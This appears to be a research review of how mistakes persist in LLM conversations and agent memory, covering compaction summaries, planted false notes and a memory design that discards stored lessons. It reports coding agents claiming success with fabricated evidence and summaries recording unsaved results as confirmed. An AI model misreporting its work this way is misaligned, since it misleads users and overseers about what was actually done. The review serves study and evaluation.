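Correct material in a conversation can also narrow the range of answers a model gives. The researchers took five programming problems and rewrote a solution to each in an unusual style, for example by listing every possible input and its answer in a table instead of computing it. Sonnet used the table approach in none of 50 attempts at first, but in all 50 after seeing it five times in its own earlier turns. On another problem, the rewritten solution as printed would crash because it calls a function that does not exist. In the paper's examples, both Sonnet and GPT-4.1 fixed the fault but kept the design. A model may therefore correct the details of an earlier attempt and still keep its plan, which is a problem if the plan is wrong.

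### Training models to ignore a wrong answer in the context

Developers could train models not to keep to their earlier errors. Nam and colleagues trained three small models with reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers, rewarding correct ones. They trained two versions of each model, one with wrong answers added to the training prompts and one without. The versions trained with wrong answers were on average 43% more accurate than the others when the models' earlier turns contained wrong answers, and 60% more accurate when the user made a wrong suggestion.

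The gains were uneven. Qwen3-4B, the most accurate of the three models, improved from 47.3% to 65.2% on average on social reasoning tests in which its earlier turns contained wrong answers. On tests of knowledge and logic, it scored 58.4% with the special training and 58.6% with ordinary training.

After the special training, Gemma 2 2B answered 14% of the GPQA-D questions correctly when the context was clean and 34% when it contained three copies of a wrong answer. The model may have learned only to avoid whatever option appears in the context, since guessing among the other three would score about 33%. In that case, it would also avoid correct answers. Testing the trained models with correct answers in their earlier turns would show whether they do this.

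Nam and colleagues found that the training does not always help a model correct its own successive attempts. They had each model answer a question three times, with its real earlier answers in the context. By the third attempt on GPQA-D, Qwen2.5-3B reached 41.9% with the special training and 40.9% with the ordinary kind, a difference of two questions out of 198. On social questions both versions reached 74.6%. The special training helped Gemma more on GPQA-D, where it reached 34.9% against 26.8%, but the specially trained version scored lower than the ordinary one on the first attempt. Nam and colleagues suggest that ignoring a planted answer restores an ability the model already had, whereas correcting a natural error may require an ability it lacks.

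### When a model answers before it has the facts

In the experiments above, someone put a wrong answer into the conversation. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, studied conversations in which models produce wrong answers themselves because the user has not finished explaining the task. They took 600 complete instructions for six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and school maths, and split each into pieces. In one maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is when he will have 60. In the split version, the first message asks only how long before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and later messages supply the numbers one at a time. A second language model played the user.

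Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance averaged 39% lower when models received an instruction in pieces, one per turn, than when they received it all at once. The two reasoning models in the study, o3 and DeepSeek R1, declined about as much as the others. When the same pieces were listed in a single message, models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so splitting the instruction had lost little information.

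The researchers then tried to rescue conversations with two models on four of the tasks.

| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces listed in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, then all of them repeated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| One piece per turn, with each message repeating the earlier ones | 61.8 | 65.3 |

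Comparing the second and fourth rows comes closest to testing whether it is better to correct a conversation or start a new one. In both, the latest message gives the model the complete list of requirements. In the fourth row the model also has the old conversation, and it scores 18 points lower in one case and 14 in the other. Restating all the requirements in the old conversation recovers about half of what the model lost, and a fresh session recovers nearly all of it. The experiment does not show how much of the remaining gap comes from the model's own wrong answers and how much from the length of the conversation.

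Other evidence suggests that a model's earlier answers make its later ones worse. In programming and maths, conversations in which the model first attempted a full answer during the first fifth of the turns ended with an average score of 30.9, compared with 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. Models that answered early did worse even though they had more turns to try again. The researchers did not control when a model answered, so harder or vaguer problems may account for some of the gap. Answers also grew longer with each attempt, as if the models were adding to their old solutions instead of replacing them. Even the correct programs from these conversations were 27% longer than correct programs written from a complete instruction.

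The effect depends on the task. Neither of the two models tested did worse when translating a document two sentences at a time, because each new piece left the earlier translations valid. An early answer does the most harm when a later fact changes the whole solution. Laban and colleagues used simulated users who revealed facts mechanically, and the 15 models they tested date from 2025 or earlier. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide for practitioners, adds that the 39% drop should not be used as an estimate for coding agents, which get error messages from their tools and change files that persist.

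### Does a model defend its own past decisions?

People often put more money into a failing project because they chose it, a tendency psychologists call escalation of commitment. If language models did the same, a user would have a reason to leave any conversation in which the model had made a bad decision. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) used a classic experiment to test OpenAI's o4-mini for this tendency.

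The model played a finance executive who gives $10 million to one of a company's two divisions. It then learned how that division had done over five years and split another $20 million between the two. In the comparison condition, a predecessor had made the first investment. Each of the four combinations of first investor and outcome ran 500 times, and the table shows the average amount that went to the division funded first.

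| Who made the first investment | The division did badly | The division did well |
|---|---|---|
| The model | $4.65 million | $14.41 million |
| A predecessor | $5.18 million | $14.19 million |

The model gave a failing division less than half of the money, and slightly less when it had made the original choice itself, so it did not escalate its commitment. Part of that difference may come from the wording, because the model was told that its job depended on sound judgement only when it had made the original choice.

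The model did escalate when the situation changed. Two copies that discussed the investment as equals escalated in 99.2% of cases, compared with 46.2% when one decided and the other advised. In another version, the model played an executive who had championed a division for over twenty years, held stock options tied to it, was going through a divorce, and had a child's college fees to pay. It gave the failing division 69% of the money on average. The context in that version contained no earlier decision by the model, only a description of a character with strong reasons to keep funding the division, so it measures how well the model plays such a character.

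Testing one model on one business case cannot show how common the behaviour is. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, show how to broaden such a test. They wrote pairs of prompts that differ only in the element meant to cause a bias, and varied them across 200 management situations. Each of the 30 biases tested appeared in at least some of the 20 models.

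Nam and colleagues' models repeated wrong answers when nothing in the conversation contradicted them, whereas o4-mini cut its losses after seeing five years of bad results. The models and tasks differ too much to conclude that the evidence explains the contrast, but the pattern suggests pasting in the failed test or the actual output before asking for another attempt, since "try again" gives the model no new information.

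### Mistakes the model does not mention

A user who continues the conversation also relies on the model to point out mistakes it can recognise. The small models that Yang and Jia tested usually didn't, but when they did retract an answer, it was usually wrong. The answers that Llama 3.1 8B retracted were wrong 90% of the time on questions about professions and birthplaces, and 77% of the time on questions about celebrities. An unprompted retraction is therefore good evidence of a mistake, but the lack of one is little reason to trust the answer. These figures cover only retractions made immediately after the answer, by models that write no reasoning trace. Yang and Jia excluded reasoning models because they retract often and keep exploring alternatives unnecessarily.

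Doubt alone may not be enough to repair an error. In school maths problems where Llama had made a mistake partway through, researchers shifted its activations towards "wrong" at the exact token of the mistake. The model then reached the right answer in 20% of cases.

Agents face the same problem over longer periods. *Failure as a Process* (2026) finds that only 18% of failed runs by command-line coding agents stopped soon after the error became impossible to recover from, and most continued long afterwards. Once an agent had settled on a wrong diagnosis, further repairs were unlikely to help because they addressed the wrong cause. In 26% of failed runs, the agent claimed success and supported the claim with fabricated evidence. Someone deciding whether to continue such a run should check the test output, because the agent's account of its progress may be false.

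### When a fresh session is worth its cost

A fresh session has to rebuild what the old one had learned, so the better choice depends on how much that costs. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) offers a simple model of one side of the problem. An agent must make T tool calls in a row, and a single failed call ends the attempt. In a clean context each call fails with probability ε₀. After a failed attempt has entered the context, each call fails with a higher probability, ε₁. The chances that a whole attempt succeeds are then

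p₀ = (1 − ε₀)ᵀ in a clean context, and p₁ = (1 − ε₁)ᵀ after a failure.

Small differences in failure rate add up over many calls. If each call fails 2% of the time in a clean attempt and 5% of the time in a contaminated one, a task that needs ten calls succeeds 82% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second.

To turn this into a decision, let an attempt cost c and let rebuilding the context cost r, both in money, time or tokens. Retrying in the old conversation until something works costs c/p₁ on average, and using a fresh session for every attempt costs (c + r)/p₀. The fresh session is cheaper when

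r/c < p₀/p₁ − 1.

In the example, starting again is worthwhile if rebuilding the context takes less than about 36% of the work of an attempt. Laban and colleagues scored models on a complete list of requirements in a fresh session and on the same list at the end of an old conversation. With their scores, the limit is 19% for GPT-4o and 27% for GPT-4o-mini. Pasting in a list of requirements normally takes far less work than that.

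Restarting may not be the better choice for an agent that has spent an hour reading a large codebase. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) cites earlier work in which agents did better by continuing a run than by restarting from nothing with the same token budget. The formula overestimates a fresh session's chance of success if p₀ is measured on all problems, because a problem that the model has already failed is probably harder than average. p₀ should therefore come from fresh attempts at such problems. The formula also ignores what the model can learn from a failed attempt, such as which fix did not work.

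Restarting can also help when the old session contains no false statements. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had worked for 8.2 hours on rebuilding a program called delta, and its context listed one unfinished item, the colouring of code in many languages. Over the next hour, the continued session checked its work against the original program 55 times, and 52 of those checks concerned that item. Its score stayed at 776 of 949 hidden tests. Two fresh sessions that started from the same code compared 37 and 22 features with the original in their first hour, while the continued session compared 6, and both passed additional tests within 30 minutes. On two other projects, the continued session kept improving, and a fresh session led early by only about half a point. Whether a session is still making progress is therefore a better guide to restarting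 than its length.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends restarting the conversation when the agent's behaviour shows that new corrections no longer change how it interprets the task. For example, the agent may acknowledge a correction and then keep editing the files it chose under the old plan.

The contents of a new session matter as much as the decision to open one. Laban and colleagues suggest asking the old conversation to consolidate everything the user has said and taking the result to a new one. The user should compare that list with their own messages, because a model that has filled gaps with assumptions may list them as requirements. It is safer to pass on raw output, such as a failing test's error message, than a diagnosis such as "the bug is in the date parser", which may be the old mistake. An agent in a new session may also pick up the mistake from code, tests and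 notes that the previous attempt left in its folder. *SWE-Residual* (2026) tests this by giving agents the same request either in the original repository or in one that still contains an earlier attempt, without warning them that the attempt exists or failed. Notes that an agent deliberately passes from one session to the next raise the same problem.

If the mistake comes back in a new session that contains none of the old answers or files, the earlier conversation did not cause it. A third session will probably reproduce the mistake, so the user needs outside information.

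## Following a false note through an agent's memory

Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *MemDoctor*, divide the path from an event to an agent's later answer into four stages. The agent writes a record, updates it as new information arrives, retrieves it when a question comes up, and answers from it. A false statement introduced in the first two stages may do no visible harm until the agent answers from it, which can be many sessions later.

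### The update rule

For an agent that rewrites its note at every step, Choi and colleagues express the update as

pₜ = f(g, pₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ).

Here g is the goal, pₜ₋₁ is the old note, aₜ₋₁ is the last action and oₜ is the new observation. The function f is the language model, which writes the new note pₜ. The agent then chooses its next action from the goal, the new observation and the new note. Earlier observations are not among the inputs, so something the agent saw ten steps ago can reach the new note only through the old one. If that observation was recorded wrongly, the agent can find the mistake only by looking again or opening the raw record.

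Most observations have no bearing on most claims in a note. For example, the agent that noted "method A beats method B by 3 points" after a test with leaked data goes on to tune method A. The training logs and error messages it sees along the way don't show whether the test set was clean. The model is right to keep claims that new observations neither support nor contradict, but this means it also keeps false ones.

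Suppose an agent's memory contains a false claim. A new observation bears on the claim in a share s of memory updates, and the model corrects the claim in a share c of those. If the updates are independent, the chance that the claim survives n of them is (1 − sc)ⁿ. With s at 10% and c at 50%, the claim has a 36% chance of surviving 20 updates. If no observation ever bears on it, s is 0 and the claim survives indefinitely. The note itself can keep s low, since an agent has little reason to recheck something its notes record as already checked.

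Successive notes therefore agree because each reuses the one before it, so their agreement does not confirm that they are correct. Ten summaries, each written from the raw record without using the others, would be better evidence, although a model can make the same mistake in all ten.

### How a false statement enters a summary

Many agents write their most important note during compaction. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* describes what went wrong in one such summary in July 2026.

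A user had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, run a script to send queries to an online service and save the replies in a file. Replies to the first two queries, A1 and A2, appeared in the terminal, but the script ran too long and the system killed it before it saved them. The compaction summary listed A1 and A2 as completed, with specific results. A new session on a different version of the model accepted this, and so did a separate chat in which the user mentioned the results. The user later opened the output file and found 11 failed queries and no successful ones.

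According to *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026), the summary treated output that had appeared on the screen as if the script had saved it. The summary also left out the exit code, 143, that the killed process had returned. The paper proposes keeping each command's exit code next to its output, and rechecking the results or marking them as unconfirmed when the code signals a failure.

The evidence doesn't fully support the paper's subtitle, which refers to fabricated results. According to the paper, both queries had succeeded on screen, so the summary presented real but unsaved results as confirmed. The paper doesn't explain how the file came to contain 11 failures if the system killed the script before it could write. The main failure is also a single incident in one user's work. The paper describes three related failures from the same two days. In one, the model reported that a database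 synchronisation was working although it had failed for 20 days, but compaction may not have played any part in that. The paper gives steps for reproducing the main failure but no results from repeated attempts.

Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, examined summaries on a larger scale. Their agent attempted 90 tasks in simulated phone and computer apps, three times each, and the summaries were written using the compaction prompt of OpenClaw, a widely used agent system. A classifier judged whether each of the 26,881 entries in the summaries had a source in a tool's output or in the previous summary. It found no source for 3.4% of the entries that recorded exact identifiers, such as names and numbers, compared with 21.0% of decisions, 67.7% of open to-dos and 86.1% of pending user requests.

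These shares are upper bounds rather than error rates, because the classifier was strict and the researchers did not count the user's instructions as a source. An accurate restatement of a request could therefore count as unsupported, as could a sensible plan, which has no source in a tool's output. To-dos still matter because the agent carries them out. In one task, the user asked the agent to send a friend some film titles "as per their request". In the summary, this became a to-do to send the comma-separated list, and the agent sent every title in the user's note, including ones the friend had not asked for.

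Min and Chen traced 35 failed runs back to the action that caused the failure. In 29 of them, that action carried out a specific entry in the summary. Tool outputs supported only 4 of those entries and contradicted 3, and the other 22 had no support. Following an unsupported entry must often be harmless, though, because the summaries contained about four unsupported decisions or to-dos each, and 226 of the 270 runs succeeded.

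In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much compaction hurts an agent's performance overall, using 200 tasks that the agent had solved in all three attempts. They stopped a successful run of each task 25%, 50% or 75% of the way through, had another model compress the history to about a tenth of its length, and let the original agent continue from the summary. The agent finished 56.7% of the tasks on average across twelve summarising models, and 68.5% with the best, Claude Opus 5.

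Some runs would have failed even with a perfect summary. The agent could take only as many further actions as the successful run had needed, and a task that it solves 80% of the time still has a 51% chance of passing the three-attempt filter. Chen and colleagues attribute two kinds of failure to the summaries. When a summary left something out, the agent tended to repeat work until it ran out of actions. When a summary presented tentative evidence as settled, the agent was more likely to stop too early. Removing doubt words from rewritten reasoning traces had a similar effect.

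*Slipstream* (2026) describes a search in which the summary replaced a confirmed answer, "Tom Thumb", with an invented one. The agent followed the false lead and never recovered. In most of the failures the paper examined, the agent's behaviour began to deviate within a few steps of compaction, so those steps are the best time to compare the summary with the raw record.

### What later updates do to a false claim

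In the single run that Choi and colleagues analysed, a new observation contradicted the agent's old note. The note placed the agent in the bathroom and said that a metal pot contained an unknown substance. The observation showed that the agent was in the kitchen and that the pot was empty. The model corrected the location but kept the false claim about the pot. Over the following updates, that claim stayed in the note despite repeated observations of an empty pot, then became vague and finally disappeared. The note never stated that the pot was empty. The location error later returned.

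Choi and colleagues call the persistence of claims that were already wrong in the incoming note *self-consistency bias*. Their evidence is this one trajectory, which they selected after the fact, from an agent built on a very small model. It shows that a false claim can persist after observations refute it, but not how often this happens or whether it happens with larger models. The researchers also trained a version of the agent to react less to changes in the old note. Its average score on unfamiliar science tasks rose from 45.2 to 48.6, but they did not count false claims in its notes, so the gain may not have come from fewer false claims.

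The model replaces some false entries with new ones instead of copying them. Of the unsupported decisions and to-dos that Min and Chen found, only 20.5% reappeared in the next summary and 5.3% were still there three summaries later. The compaction prompt asks for next steps each time, and the model made up new ones, so deleting an invented plan once is not enough. Facts are more likely to persist, because the model has to carry them over from the old note.

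Errors may also compound. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), the clearest case is an agent that got worse at the same problems it had built its memory from. Each update rewrote what earlier updates had written, so small generalisation errors accumulated.

*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on that family of models, describes a similar problem in an independent developer's project in which Gemini 2.5 Pro played Pokémon Blue. The program summarised the history every 100 turns, compressed the summaries again every 1,000 turns, and kept a list of goals in the context. In the game, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes, the guard wants an item called TEA, which does not exist in the original. The model repeatedly took up the goal of finding the TEA and spent many hours on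 it.

The initial error probably came from the model's training data, which presumably included text about both versions of the game. The error then persisted because it was on the goal list. The report calls it *context poisoning* when misinformation about the game fills many parts of the context, such as the goals and the summary, and takes a very long time to undo. A second instance of Gemini reviewed the play every 25 turns to point out hallucinations, but it read the same context, and the report lists this reviewer as one source of the fixations. In a second run, the developer told the model to ignore what it knew about the game. This avoided several errors carried over from other versions but may have deprived the model of useful knowledge. *Gemini 2.5* gives no count of these episodes, so this early example doesn't show how common they are.

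Deleting the history would remove the true claims along with the false ones, which can make the agent fail more often. In Min and Chen's comparison, an agent running GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded in 84.1% of attempts at 168 app tasks when it kept the full history, 76.8% when a summary replaced the older history, and 53.2% when the older history was dropped. On the hardest tasks, success fell from 69.8% with the full history to 18.5% with the older part dropped.

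How much the agent loses depends on what it can recover from elsewhere. In Chen and colleagues' software tasks, an agent that resumed halfway with only the edited code, and no history or summary, succeeded 58.1% of the time. A summary raised this to 72.7%. In web searches, where the evidence existed only in the context, a summary helped a lot at every stage. Choi and colleagues therefore argue for judging a memory by both the errors that persist in it and the valid facts it retains.

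Min and Chen propose a narrower form of deletion that removes only summary entries without a source. It increased the share of tasks that the agent solved in all three attempts by 2.1% to 8.9% compared with unfiltered summaries. The check can catch a false claim when it first appears. But it accepts the previous summary as a source, so a false claim that gets into one summary can pass the check in the next.

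### From a stored error to a wrong answer

Jiang and colleagues followed planted errors through all four stages. Their system stored facts from long conversations with images as separate records and merged related ones as the conversation went on. The researchers chose questions that the system answered correctly, changed the records that contained the answer, replayed the rest of the conversation with the changed memory and asked again. They either replaced the right value with a plausible wrong one (a *distortion*) or removed it (an *omission*). After an omission, for example, a record of a 20–40% reduction in delivery time might describe the reduction only as "a significant amount".

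Replaying a conversation can change a model's answers even when every fact stays the same, so the researchers paired each planted error with a control edit that reordered the sentences of the same records. They counted only the difference between the two replays as the effect of the error.

| | Distortion | Omission |
|---|---|---|
| Number planted | 133 | 130 |
| Still in memory at the end | 80% | 65% |
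| Wrong answers after the planted error | 45% | 28% |
| Wrong answers after the control edit | 2% | 3% |
| Wrong answers that cited the altered record | 97% | 62% |
| Increase when nothing else held the fact | 68 points | 59 points |
| Increase when other evidence was available | 10 points | 5 points |

Distortions raised the rate of wrong answers by 43 percentage points (95% confidence interval 35 to 53). Of the wrong answers, 97% cited the altered record, so a user who checked those citations against the agent's memory would find them accurate. Checking the memory against the original conversation would expose the error.

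The last two rows support keeping independent evidence. When other records or images still held the right value, the system usually found it, and a distortion lowered the score by 10 points instead of 68. A copy of the false note in another file would not help, since it would contain the same error.

The system was also poor at diagnosing its own errors. When it wasn't told that an answer was wrong, it missed two thirds of the distortions. When it was told, it mostly attributed the error to the answering stage, because the record it had cited appeared to support the answer. A check that uses only memory can't detect an error shared by every record and every earlier version. Detecting one requires outside evidence, such as the original source or a failed prediction.

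These figures cover only errors that the researchers kept because the altered records, read alone, led to the wrong answer. They planted one error at a time, and the same 30-billion-parameter model wrote the errors, ran the memory and judged the answers. The task was answering questions about conversations, so an agent that can run experiments may do better or worse. In a separate analysis, Jiang and colleagues studied failures that arose naturally in a smaller system and could trace 394 of them to a particular stage. Errors in writing notes caused 18% of these, errors in updating notes 10%, failures in retrieving notes 34%, and errors in answering the rest. Faulty notes were therefore a less common cause than failing to find a good note.

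### Errors that leave the conversation but stay in memory

A false answer can affect later answers through the agent's memory or through the user. If an assistant wrongly says that a user's flight leaves on Tuesday, it may save "flight on Tuesday" to memory, and the user may ask which hotel to book for Tuesday night. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, separated the two paths.

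They built 144 conversations of 15 turns with a simulated user and planted an error in the assistant's third answer. For each planted error they also wrote a matching correct answer. One of the two versions went to the memory updater, and one went to the model that wrote the user's next question. This gave four runs of each conversation, in which the error entered by neither path, by memory alone, by the user's question alone, or by both. Let Y be the rate at which the error shows up later, with the memory condition as the first subscript and the question condition as the second, c for correct and e for error. Then

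memory effect = Y_ec − Y_cc,
question effect = Y_ce − Y_cc,
total effect = Y_ee − Y_cc.

The researchers looked for the error in the stored memory, in the assistant's ordinary answers and in its answers to a direct question about the fact. They also compared the probabilities the model assigned to the false and the true answer.

The error soon faded from ordinary answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, the total effect fell from 58 points one turn after the error to 4 points after twelve turns, and for OLMo3-7B it fell from 64 to 7. The error lasted longer in the memory and under direct questioning, especially for Qwen. Xiao and colleagues call this remaining error latent. Later questions were often about something else, so the assistant had no reason to state the false fact, but it could still do so when asked. A tester who reads only the ordinary answers would think the error was gone.

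The memory path had the larger and more lasting effect, whether measured in the memory itself, by direct questioning or by the probabilities. This is probably because the assistant reads its memory before every answer, whereas a misled question matters only while the conversation stays on the subject. The comparison somewhat favours memory, because the researchers kept only the conversations in which the planted error had reached the memory (125 for Qwen and 120 for OLMo).

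Repairs gave the same ranking. In a test with Qwen only, the researchers waited until shortly after the error, then restored the memory, the conversation, or both to what they would have been without it. They measured how much more often the model gave the false answer to a direct question than in a run that never contained the error.

| Repair | Remaining effect | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.178 | |
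| Conversation only | 0.129 | 27.5% |
| Memory only | 0.053 | 70.2% |
| Both | 0.003 | 98.3% |

A user who corrects an agent in the chat should therefore also check its saved notes, and one who edits the notes should start a new session. The researchers could restore a clean copy of the notes because they had run the same conversation without the error. A user has no such copy and may miss a false claim that the agent has since reworded or merged with others.

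The design of the memory also affected how long an error lasted. The planted error faded from the stored text when the model rewrote its memory after every turn, but it remained when the system stored each exchange as a separate entry and retrieved the three most relevant. Rewriting can lose errors as well as facts, while separate entries preserve both.

### The planted-note test

A tester can find out how their agent handles a false note by planting one and following it. The test needs a copy of the agent's memory and files to keep the false note out of the real ones.

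1. **Choose a fact that decides something.** Suppose the raw record shows that method B beat method A on a clean test set, and the agent has to pick one for its next ten experiments. With a true note, it should reliably pick B. In a fresh session with the raw record, the model should be able to tell which method won, because otherwise the test measures ignorance.
2. **Write the false note and a control.** The false note names A as the winner and changes nothing else. The control keeps B as the winner and reorders the sentences. Both should read like the agent's usual notes.
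3. **Run the agent from the same starting point with each note,** many times, and long enough for several updates or compactions. Do this once with the raw record within the agent's reach and once without it.
4. **Record five things in every run,** as in the table below.
5. **Put the true value back at the end** and ask for the decision again. If the agent now picks B, the false value caused the wrong choice. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, restoring the fact reversed 209 of 267 wrong answers, and most of the rest were chance or also occurred with the control.

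| Question | What to record | What the result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Is it stored? | After each update, whether a separate copy of the model, given only the memory, names A as the winner | If the claim disappears, check whether true notes disappear too |
| Is it retrieved? | Whether the note was in the context when the agent made the decision | A false note that the agent never loads is latent and may matter later |
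| Is it cited? | Whether the agent gives the note as its reason | A citation shows where the error came from, not that the claim is true |
| Is it acted on? | Whether the agent spends its experiments on A | Compare with the control, since the agent may sometimes pick A anyway |
| Is it corrected? | Whether the agent replaces the claim with the true one, makes it vague or drops it, and whether it returns | Only replacement is a correction, and it has to last |

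Each result suggests a different repair. If the agent loads the note and acts on it even though the raw record is available, requiring it to open the record before an important decision may help. If it chooses well only when it has the record, the tester has to keep the record available. Editing the note may not be enough if the agent has already run experiments influenced by it, because their logs can lead to error reproduction, a term that Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) introduced in *More Memory, Worse Agents*.

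Smaller effects take more runs to measure. If the agent picks A in 30 of 50 runs with the false note and in 4 of 50 with the control, the effect is 52 points, give or take about 16. Jiang and colleagues measured an effect of about 10 points when other evidence was available. With 50 runs of each kind, the uncertainty on an effect that size would also be about 10 points. With 200 of each, it would be about 5.

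The planted-note test begins with a false note already in memory, so it does not show how readily the agent writes false notes itself. To find out, a tester can deliberately repeat the Claude Code incident by running a script that prints two results, killing it before it saves them, and then triggering compaction. If the summary lists the results as confirmed, the agent has written a false note on its own. The tester can then use such notes instead of invented ones in the planted-note test, so that the errors are more like those the agent will meet in real work.

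## Choosing what an agent keeps between tasks

An agent that keeps nothing between tasks repeats work it has already done, but anything it keeps may contain mistakes. In the running example, the agent could keep the log of its comparison, the note that method A won, or both. If it keeps only the log, it could write a new summary whenever a task needs one and discard the summary when the task ends.

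| What the agent keeps | Advantages | Costs and risks |
|---|---|---|
| Raw records | They preserve details that a summary would drop, such as the list of data files, and take no extra model call to write | They are long, so only a few fit in the context, and the agent has to interpret them again for every task |
| Conclusions | They are short, easy to find and may apply to tasks that look different | They can lose their conditions, and an error reaches every task that loads them |
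| Both | The agent can check a conclusion against the record behind it | Records and conclusions compete for space, and the agent may never check |
| Fresh conclusions, discarded after each task | They fit the current task, and a mistaken one does not pass directly to the next | They often need an extra model call, and the agent cannot reuse one that was right |

Storing correct conclusions can help an agent a lot. In their work on error reproduction, Wang and colleagues gave the open model Qwen3-Coder-Next 30 tasks in simulated apps. It solved 23% of them without stored rules, 40% with correct rules that another model had prepared, and 20% with incorrect rules on the same subjects. That is about five more tasks with the correct rules and about one fewer with the incorrect ones. The rules stayed fixed, however, so the test did not measure what happens when an agent acts on a wrong rule and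 then learns from the results.

*Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) also supports storing conclusions. Its agent distils its search for better solutions into lessons and strategies that guide later attempts. On five mathematical tasks, this gave better scores in every setting than adjusting the model's weights during the search. With one small model, it also cut computation by more than 80%. The comparison did not include raw records, so it shows that stored lessons can be useful but not that they are the best thing to store.

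### How a deleted rule comes back

A false note can persist because an agent copies it from one version of its memory to the next. Error reproduction needs no copying:

1. The agent stores a false rule, such as "method A beats method B".
2. It loads the rule for later tasks and acts on it, running ten variants of A and none of B.
3. The system saves the logs, which accurately record what the agent did but contain results only for A.
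4. The user deletes the rule. The logs stay.
5. The agent summarises the logs to extract lessons. All the best results come from A, so it concludes that A is the better method.
6. It stores this conclusion, which shapes the next experiments.

Wang and colleagues split this process into three probabilities. Let q be the chance that the records going into a summary include one made under a faulty rule, α the chance that the summary then produces a faulty rule, and η the chance that the system stores that rule. The chance that a faulty rule enters memory this way is

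q × α × η.

Suppose, for illustration, that q is 60%, α is 30% and η is 90%. The chance is then about 16% for each summary, and the chance that it happens at least once in ten independent summaries is about 83%. The real values would change as the memory changes. The formula doesn't imply that errors accumulate, because an agent could produce just as many faulty rules from records that no faulty rule had influenced.

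It does help in choosing a repair. Leaving out every record made under the faulty rule brings q to zero, but the system can do this only if it logged which rules were in context during each run. Checking new rules against outside evidence before storing them lowers η. Deleting the original rule prevents new runs under it but leaves the old logs and any rules already derived from them.

### Keeping the record and rewriting the lesson

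Wang and colleagues propose a design called Anti-Persistence, which stores what the agent did and whether it succeeded, but none of the lessons it drew. Before each task, the agent uses its records in one of four modes:

- *None*: it reads the most similar past attempts directly.
- *Imitation*: it extracts patterns of action from successful attempts.
- *Strategic*: it writes a higher-level plan based on successful attempts.
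- *Corrective*: it writes rules for avoiding the mistakes in failed attempts, with one success for contrast if there is one.

To choose a mode, the agent looks up the ten most similar past tasks in a log of outcomes. Each attempt earned 1 for success or 0 for failure, minus 0.05 if it needed an extra model call to write guidance. The agent averages these rewards for each mode, giving more weight to similar and recent tasks, and adds a bonus for modes it has rarely tried:

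score = average reward + 0.5 × √(ln N ÷ n)

N is the number of attempts the agent looked up, and n is the number of those that used the mode. The agent picks the mode with the highest score, except during an initial period, when it tries each mode in turn, and on one task in ten, when it picks at random.

The paper illustrates this with an invented task, heating an egg and putting it on the dining table. Two of the ten similar attempts used the corrective mode. Their average reward was 0.65, after a larger penalty of 0.20 for the extra call, and adding a bonus of 0.54 gives the mode a score of 1.19. Reading the records directly has the same bonus but an average reward of 0.10, so it scores 0.64. The agent therefore chooses the corrective mode and reads its failed attempts. In one, it tried to heat a tomato it wasn't holding, and in another, it put a potato on the table before heating it.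 It uses these to write rules such as "do not heat an object unless you are holding it". After the task, it saves the actions and the outcome and discards the rules.

### Ten rounds in three simulated environments

The researchers tested the design in ALFWorld, where an agent does household chores described in text, in WebShop, where it looks for a product that matches a request, and in ScienceWorld, where it does elementary science experiments. They used three open models, Llama-4-Scout, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma-4-31B. In each of ten rounds, the agent attempted 50 training tasks and updated its memory. The researchers then froze the memory and tested the agent on 134 separate tasks in ALFWorld, 100 in WebShop and 60 in ScienceWorld. They ran the whole procedure with three random seeds.

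The table shows success after the tenth round. The averages give equal weight to all nine combinations of model and environment.

| What the agent kept | Success of Llama-4-Scout in ScienceWorld | Model calls per task in that setting | Average success | Average model calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.4% | not reported | 40.6% | not reported |
| Raw records and conclusions | 7.2% | 1.15 | 49.3% | 9.5 |
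| Conclusions | 18.9% | 1.33 | 49.0% | 10.2 |
| Raw records | 20.0% | 5.25 | 53.5% | 9.5 |
| Raw records, with fresh conclusions | 30.6% | 3.56 | 59.9% | 9.3 |

In ScienceWorld, Llama did worse with both kinds of memory than with none, but false rules may not be the main reason. It averaged 1.15 calls per task, although each task allowed 50 steps, so most attempts must have ended almost immediately. Wang and colleagues note that short runs and low success under this kind of memory are consistent with agents stopping too early, but they do not claim to know why.

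Anti-Persistence had the highest success rate in seven of the nine combinations. Both exceptions were with Gemma. In ALFWorld, Anti-Persistence reached 97.3%, about one task behind the 98.0% of Reflexion, an older method in which an agent writes reflections on its own failures. In ScienceWorld, keeping both raw records and conclusions reached 56.3%, compared with 54.1% for Anti-Persistence, whose results there varied by about 6 points between seeds. Gemma had the best results without memory, and it was the only model that ever did better with both kinds of memory than with raw records alone. Stored conclusions may therefore do less harm when a stronger model writes and reads them, though three models are too few to establish this.

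These comparisons change several things at once, but a narrower test varied only whether the agent discarded its new conclusions or stored them for later tasks. Storing them cut Llama's success rate from 54.7% to 26.7% in ALFWorld and from 46.3% to 34.0% in WebShop. Qwen's fell from 96.0% to 92.7% in ALFWorld and from 54.0% to 47.3% in WebShop. This is the paper's best evidence that storing conclusions did harm, but it doesn't show whether the harm came from the conclusions being false or from the space they took up in the context.

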